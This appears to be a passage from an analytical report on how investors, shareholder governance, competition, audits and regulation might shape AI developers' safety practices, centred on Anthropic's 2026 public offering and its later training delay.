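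Anthropic passes the second test easily. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, for a total of about $248 billion. Its contractual commitments for the 12 months from the end of September are $70.7 billion, or about $17 billion for 90 days if the payments are spread evenly. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. Anthropic could lose a full quarter's revenue, meet those commitments and still have well over $200 billion, and customers would keep paying for existing models if a new one were delayed.

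Anthropic would find a series of delays harder to afford. It has about $900 billion of longer-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and needs to grow rapidly to pay for them. Sharma's test also covers financial forecasts and staff pay, which could make managers reluctant to pause even when the company was far from running out of cash.

Sharma's third test, the hardest to pass, is that any bypass be reported promptly to a board committee, with a plan to correct it and clear consequences for whoever was responsible. Anthropic has a board committee on safety and risk, and the trust can remove the directors it elects. But removing a director is a slow and indirect way to punish a manager for releasing a model too early. Sharma still advises investors to ask who makes sure that required approvals come before a release.

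### Warnings before the sale, and how the shares sold

SOC Investment Group tried to delay Anthropic's public offering before the company had any public shareholders to organise. In September 2026 it asked Anthropic to wait "over safety concerns", according to the Investing.com report *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. In October it wrote to three of the banks selling the shares, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, asking them to postpone the sale. On 10 November it urged prospective investors to be cautious. Going to the banks made sense because they could still delay the offering, while an investor who declined to buy would leave more shares for others.

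On 18 November, *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reported that researchers and investors who specialise in environmental, social and governance (ESG) risk also saw such risks in Anthropic's business model and finances, on top of earlier concerns about governance and transparency. The rating firm Sustainalytics compared Anthropic with OpenAI on six aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, accountability and transparency. One of the main examples in its *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) is a US government directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model worldwide within days of launch, which made a dispute about an AI model a revenue risk for investors.

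The shares sold anyway at $83, the price Anthropic set on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had used their full option to buy 147 million more, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares. That is about $94 billion of stock, not counting a private sale of $26 billion to seven technology companies. On 20 November the shares closed at $88.91, 7% above the offer price.

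In early November it seemed that Anthropic might have to accept less than the $1.5 trillion valuation it wanted, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* attributed this to a sell-off in technology stocks that had unsettled key investors. The warnings may have put off some buyers, but not enough to leave shares unsold.

### Does founder control help or hurt safety?

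Founder control weakens any investor who wants more safety than the founders do. NBIM could persuade every shareholder except the founders to demand outside audits of each model and still lose the vote. Even before the founders received their special share, Brannon (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers*, complained that Anthropic wanted the public to finance a company "they cannot realistically control". Brannon was concerned about returns, but the complaint also applies to an investor worried about accidents.

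The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement, which went ahead. Shareholders had little financial reason to refuse. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures don't show that founder control improves returns, because successful founders may be better placed to insist on it, but they help explain why investors accept it.

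The same votes also protect safety decisions from investors who want higher profits. At BP, a hedge fund with about 5% of the shares helped end the company's renewable energy plan. A fund with 5% of Anthropic could complain about a delayed release, but it could not credibly threaten to outvote the founders or replace a majority of the board. In KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Reuters reporters similarly describe the structure as insulating the company from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity.

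For now, the protection probably matters more than the lost votes. The AI proposals described above were requests for reports, SOC's latest proposals are about returns, and buyers took every Anthropic share on offer despite the safety warnings. There is little sign that most outside shareholders would accept lower profits for more safety. But founder control protects whatever the founders decide, including releasing a model too early. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and says the company's core plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI.

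The trust is supposed to guard against the founders getting this wrong. Its four current members include a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety one. The founders can overrule it if they act together with employees. Frazier called relying on the trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped pick the first trustees.

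The founders' special share disappears once the company has gone 90 days with fewer than three of the seven still there. Class A holders would then decide shareholder proposals and elect the three directors that the trust doesn't choose. But they could not replace all three at once, because the board would switch to staggered three-year terms.

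## Testing whether the demands survive competition

A company usually has to give something up to meet an investor's safety demands. If it has other offers, it can compare that sacrifice with what it would lose by taking money from an investor who asks for less.

### How much a founder will give up

Suppose a fund offers a company $100 million and values it at $900 million before the investment. The company will be worth $1 billion afterwards, and the fund will own 10%. The next-best investor has no safety terms but values the company at only $850 million, so its $100 million would buy 100 / 950, or about 10.5%. Switching would cost the founders (taken here to own all the existing shares) about half a percent of a $1 billion company:

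$1 billion × (10.53% − 10%) ≈ $5.3 million

They will refuse any demand that costs them more than this. The limit depends almost entirely on the rival offer:

| Next-best investor's valuation | Stake it would take | Most the founders will give up |
|---|---|---|
| $900 million | 10% | Nothing |
| $850 million | 10.5% | $5.3 million |
| $600 million | 14.3% | $43 million |
| No other offer | None | Whatever the $100 million is worth to them |

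The fund can raise the limit by paying more. If it valued the company at $950 million, it would take 9.5%, and the founders would give up about $10 million before switching. But the difference comes out of the fund's return, so its limited partners would in effect pay for the safety programme.

Some demands survive competition. An incident log that costs $200,000 a year is well under a limit of $5.3 million, but a two-month delay that lets a rival take the market would probably exceed it. Founders with several offers will therefore tend to accept reporting duties and refuse to let anyone hold back a release. The example assumes that founders care only about money, but some would run the tests anyway.

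The largest developers can be even harder to pressure. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its public offering, so it could have turned away almost any single investor.

### Selling the shares

Selling listed shares takes no money from the company, because another investor buys them. As Zinner points out, trading in Anthropic's shares after the offering did not change what the company had raised. A sale hurts a company mainly by lowering the price at which it later issues new shares. If that price falls by 1%, a company raising $10 billion must issue shares worth about $100 million more.

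Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, modelled how much organised selling raises the cost of capital, the return that a company must offer investors. When some investors refuse to hold certain companies, the others must hold more of them and want a higher return for doing so. In simplified form, and when few investors divest, the increase is roughly:

P × f × d × (1 − ρ²)

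If investors expect shares to return 6 percentage points more than safe assets (P), investors holding 2% of the money divest (f), the targeted companies make up 20% of the market (d), and their returns have a correlation of 0.8 with those of other shares (ρ), the cost of capital rises by less than 0.01 percentage points. Ten times as much divestment would raise it by about 0.1 points. Using US data, Berk and van Binsbergen also estimated an effect too small to change investment decisions, and they detected none when companies' environmental and social status changed.

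Some contrary evidence suggests that companies avoided by institutional investors paid more for capital. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The Price of Sin*, found that US pension funds and similar institutions held less stock in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, whose shares returned about a quarter of a percentage point a month more than those of comparable companies. However, Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, attributed the extra return to other features of the companies, such as high profitability.

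These results probably apply to listed AI companies, many of whose shares are held by index funds that can't sell them over a safety dispute. They apply less well to private developers, where a few investors supply most of the money and one withdrawal could make a funding round fail. Even then, withholding money could backfire. Hartzmark and Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that heavily polluting companies became more polluting when their financing costs rose. A developer short of cash might similarly cut spending on testing before spending on its product.

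### How often engagement works

Engagement has a better record than selling, though it usually fails. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) studied one large asset manager's private records of 2,152 engagements with 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded. When an engagement succeeded, the company's shares beat expectations by about 7% in the year after the manager first made contact. When it failed, there was no unusual return. Success was more likely at companies that had a reputation to protect and could afford the change. On environmental and social questions, it also helped if investors worked together.

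The largest AI developers have both the reputation and the money. But the 18% success rate comes from the records of the investor that made the requests, and few of those requests can have cost a company as much as holding back its main product while rivals release theirs. The rate is probably too optimistic for a demand to delay a model, though it could be too low for a request to publish test results. The returns also don't prove that engagement raised share prices, since companies with good prospects may find it easier to agree.

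### OpenAI's investors push the other way

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after what Stokel-Walker describes as an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

OpenAI's investors had no vote on the board's decision to fire Sam Altman, because a nonprofit controlled the company they had invested in. Their influence came from the jobs they could offer its staff elsewhere. Microsoft, the largest investor, said it would hire Altman and colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board stood to lose most of its staff if it kept to its decision.

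An independent review found that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, although people sometimes describe the episode as investors overruling a board that wanted more safety. But the investors pressed for Altman's return long before the review had established why the board acted, so a board that dismissed a chief executive over safety could expect similar pressure.

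OpenAI's later funding rounds show how effective investment terms can be when investors strongly want a change. In October 2024, the company raised $6.6 billion on terms that, according to press reports, let investors ask for their money back if it did not change its corporate structure within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion and announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

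OpenAI finished turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit holds 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director. Investors had made $20 billion depend on completing the change by a deadline, much as a venture fund could make a payment depend on a safety test. They used those terms to get a company that was easier to invest in. The nonprofit safety committee's explicit power to halt a release came instead from an agreement with California's attorney general.

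### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows instructions and human values. Anthropic could extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

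Nolan mentions no vote by the board, the trust or the shareholders. Amodei said publicly that no incident had prompted the training delay, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). There is no sign that investors asked for it. SOC Investment Group had asked that autumn for the share offering, rather than the training, to be delayed on safety grounds.

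The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, but this is weak evidence that shareholders reward caution. Near the offer price, a 7% rise adds about $100 billion to Anthropic's value, or six times its revenue in the third quarter. Six more weeks of preparation seem unlikely to have been worth that much. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Some experts thought the rumours were overblown, but an investor who believed them might have bought the shares because the company's technology looked stronger.

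Shareholders also knew when they bought that safety measures could slow the company, so a delay was not entirely new to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported on the first day of trading that the prospectus disclosed an earlier or overlapping delay and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and affect its revenue.

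The episode shows that Anthropic could announce a delay without an immediate fall in its share price. But its existing models stayed on sale, so the delay put little current revenue at risk. In October, Mowshowitz had read the company's filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own and would lose to rivals unless its AI could speed up AI development. A six-week delay is slightly more restraint than that reading suggested, but it is a much smaller test than giving up the lead. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, while Anthropic is trying 14 days.

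### What investors themselves want

Some venture investors reject safety demands on principle. In October 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI would cause deaths the technology could have prevented. He listed "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas behind what he saw as a campaign against technology. An investor who believes this will gladly make the next-best offer in the example above. Investors who make safety demands therefore can't assume that better questionnaires would persuade everyone to join them.

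His investments are more varied than the manifesto suggests. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* lists him among the backers of ex/ante, a venture fund for technology that gives people more control over their privacy and data. He may be happy to fund safety products while still opposing safety requirements.

Other investors, including most of those in Reframe Venture's survey, regard responsible AI as good business. *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* explains the reasoning: people use AI systems they trust, wider use creates larger markets, and those markets attract investment, which can reward the safer companies. This is plausible for errors that customers notice, but much less so for dangers that they can't see or that fall on other people.

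Amodei (2026) makes a related case for what he calls a race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In his main example the pressure comes from staff, who were also decisive at OpenAI. A rich developer may find researchers with scarce skills harder to replace than investors.

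Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI. Copying its safety practices would not make up for this if those practices are inadequate.

A few investors hold small stakes to learn about the industry. The Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought a combined $5 million stake in Anthropic. It had grown about 30-fold, to some $150 million, when ImpactAlpha reported on it. The stake gave them a better view of the industry, which could help them support better regulation. There is no report that it changed any decision at Anthropic.

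Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has far more at stake. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his holding is worth about $18 billion. On the rough share count used earlier, that is a little over 1% of the company.

In a BBC interview in December 2026, Tallinn called for a moratorium on training new models. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) quotes him as saying, "That process needs to stop." According to *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (Daily Baltic, 2026), he said people could keep using existing models in the meantime, and he approved of the US government's decision to block one of Anthropic's most advanced models. One of Anthropic's largest early backers was thus asking governments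 to stop training that its management considers necessary. Because the founders control the general vote, he had little prospect of securing a moratorium through a shareholder proposal.

### When competition raises safety spending

Competition between AI companies may make them less safe. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, agrees and argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a race among a few companies for market share and investors' cash is a recipe for the worst outcomes.

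For everyday errors, however, competition can have the opposite effect. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, each firm negotiates a fee with it, and the firms then decide on their own safety spending and how much to sell. Each firm's cost per unit of output is:

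c = a + b / nᵝ

Here n is the effective amount of data used for safety training, and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the cost of accidents, such as bad legal advice from the chatbot. It shrinks as n grows, at a rate that depends on β.

A firm that reduces this cost can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Suppose two firms sell similar products and each can spend $10 million to reduce its unit cost from 0.40 to 0.35. With a market size of $1 billion and a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, Tsoy's profit formula gives these changes:

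| Who spends $10 million | First firm's profit, after the spending | Second firm's profit, after the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No change | No change |
| Only the first | +$3.6 million | −$5.0 million |
| Both | −$2.0 million | −$2.0 million |

This example uses invented inputs and holds fees fixed. Each firm earns more by spending on safety, whatever the other does, so both spend and both earn less than if neither had. Their customers get safer products. The example illustrates the model's general result that competition usually leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

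This result counts against the idea that large institutions will demand safety because they own the whole market. An investor who owned both firms would gain $4 million if neither spent anything on safety. The investor would still want the firms to spend if this prevented accidents that would cost its other holdings more than $4 million, but owning both competitors is a reason to want less spending.

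The provider may spend too little on safety because it pays for the whole improvement but gets only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose better safety training costs the provider $10 million and is worth $16 million to the firms that rent its model. If negotiations give the provider half of that value, it would get back only $8 million, so it doesn't do the training. Investors who want to fix this would therefore do better to press the provider than the start-ups that rent its model, but ordinary venture funds have more influence over the start-ups.

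Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies errors that become rarer with more safety data. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot misleads them, but much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the market. The main version of Tsoy's model also has only one provider, so it can't be used to determine whether Anthropic and OpenAI make each other less careful.

### Comparable disclosure and independent audits

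The GPAI expert group, which works on trustworthy AI investment alongside the OECD, wants to give investors comparable information about AI companies. In the bargaining example, if this information shows that the company is poorly run, the second investor may lower its $850 million valuation, which gives the first fund more room to ask for improvements. But if the second investor doesn't care about the risk, or expects outsiders to bear it, the information won't change its valuation.

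Investors also need to know whether the information is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts inspect confidential records, interview staff and examine how a developer makes safety decisions, including those about models it uses only internally. It defines four levels of assurance and recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, for all developers of the most advanced AI. It also recommends that the leading companies soon reach the second, which gives auditors deeper access and relies less on the companies' own statements. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

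A fund could ask for a first-level audit today, and many founders would probably accept the cost. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and they want findings to expire when the system changes. An investor can learn from an audit that a developer's safeguards are poor, but must still be willing to lose the deal over them.

### Joint demands and legal duties

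If every investor made the same demand, founders would have nobody to switch to. The limit in the example would rise from $5.3 million to whatever the investment is worth to the founders. But each investor could win the deal by leaving the agreement, and an investor with Andreessen's views would never join.

Such an agreement could also break competition law. In November 2024, Texas and other US states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings and climate commitments to push coal companies to cut output. The firms denied it, and in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. For AI investors, sharing a questionnaire carries much less risk than agreeing to withhold money until several developers slow down. The more a joint demand restricts what competing companies produce, the more closely it resembles the conduct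 alleged in the Texas case.

Legal duties avoid both problems because they bind every company, whoever its investors are, so a founder can't escape a required test by choosing another fund. Amodei proposes laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators with employee-like access to developers. The laws would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, and block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety keeps up. He wants these rules in addition to liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

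In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises safety spending, although a very strict one could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. The law that already governs Anthropic is much weaker. The company's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to delay the release of an AI model but doesn't require them to.

Investors can help such laws pass by asking companies what they lobby for. ImpactAlpha reports that OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, even though the bill contained risk-management ideas Altman had earlier proposed, and that the governor vetoed the bill after OpenAI urged him to. A demand to stop opposing a safety law puts a developer at less of a disadvantage than a demand to slow down alone, because the law would slow its rivals too.
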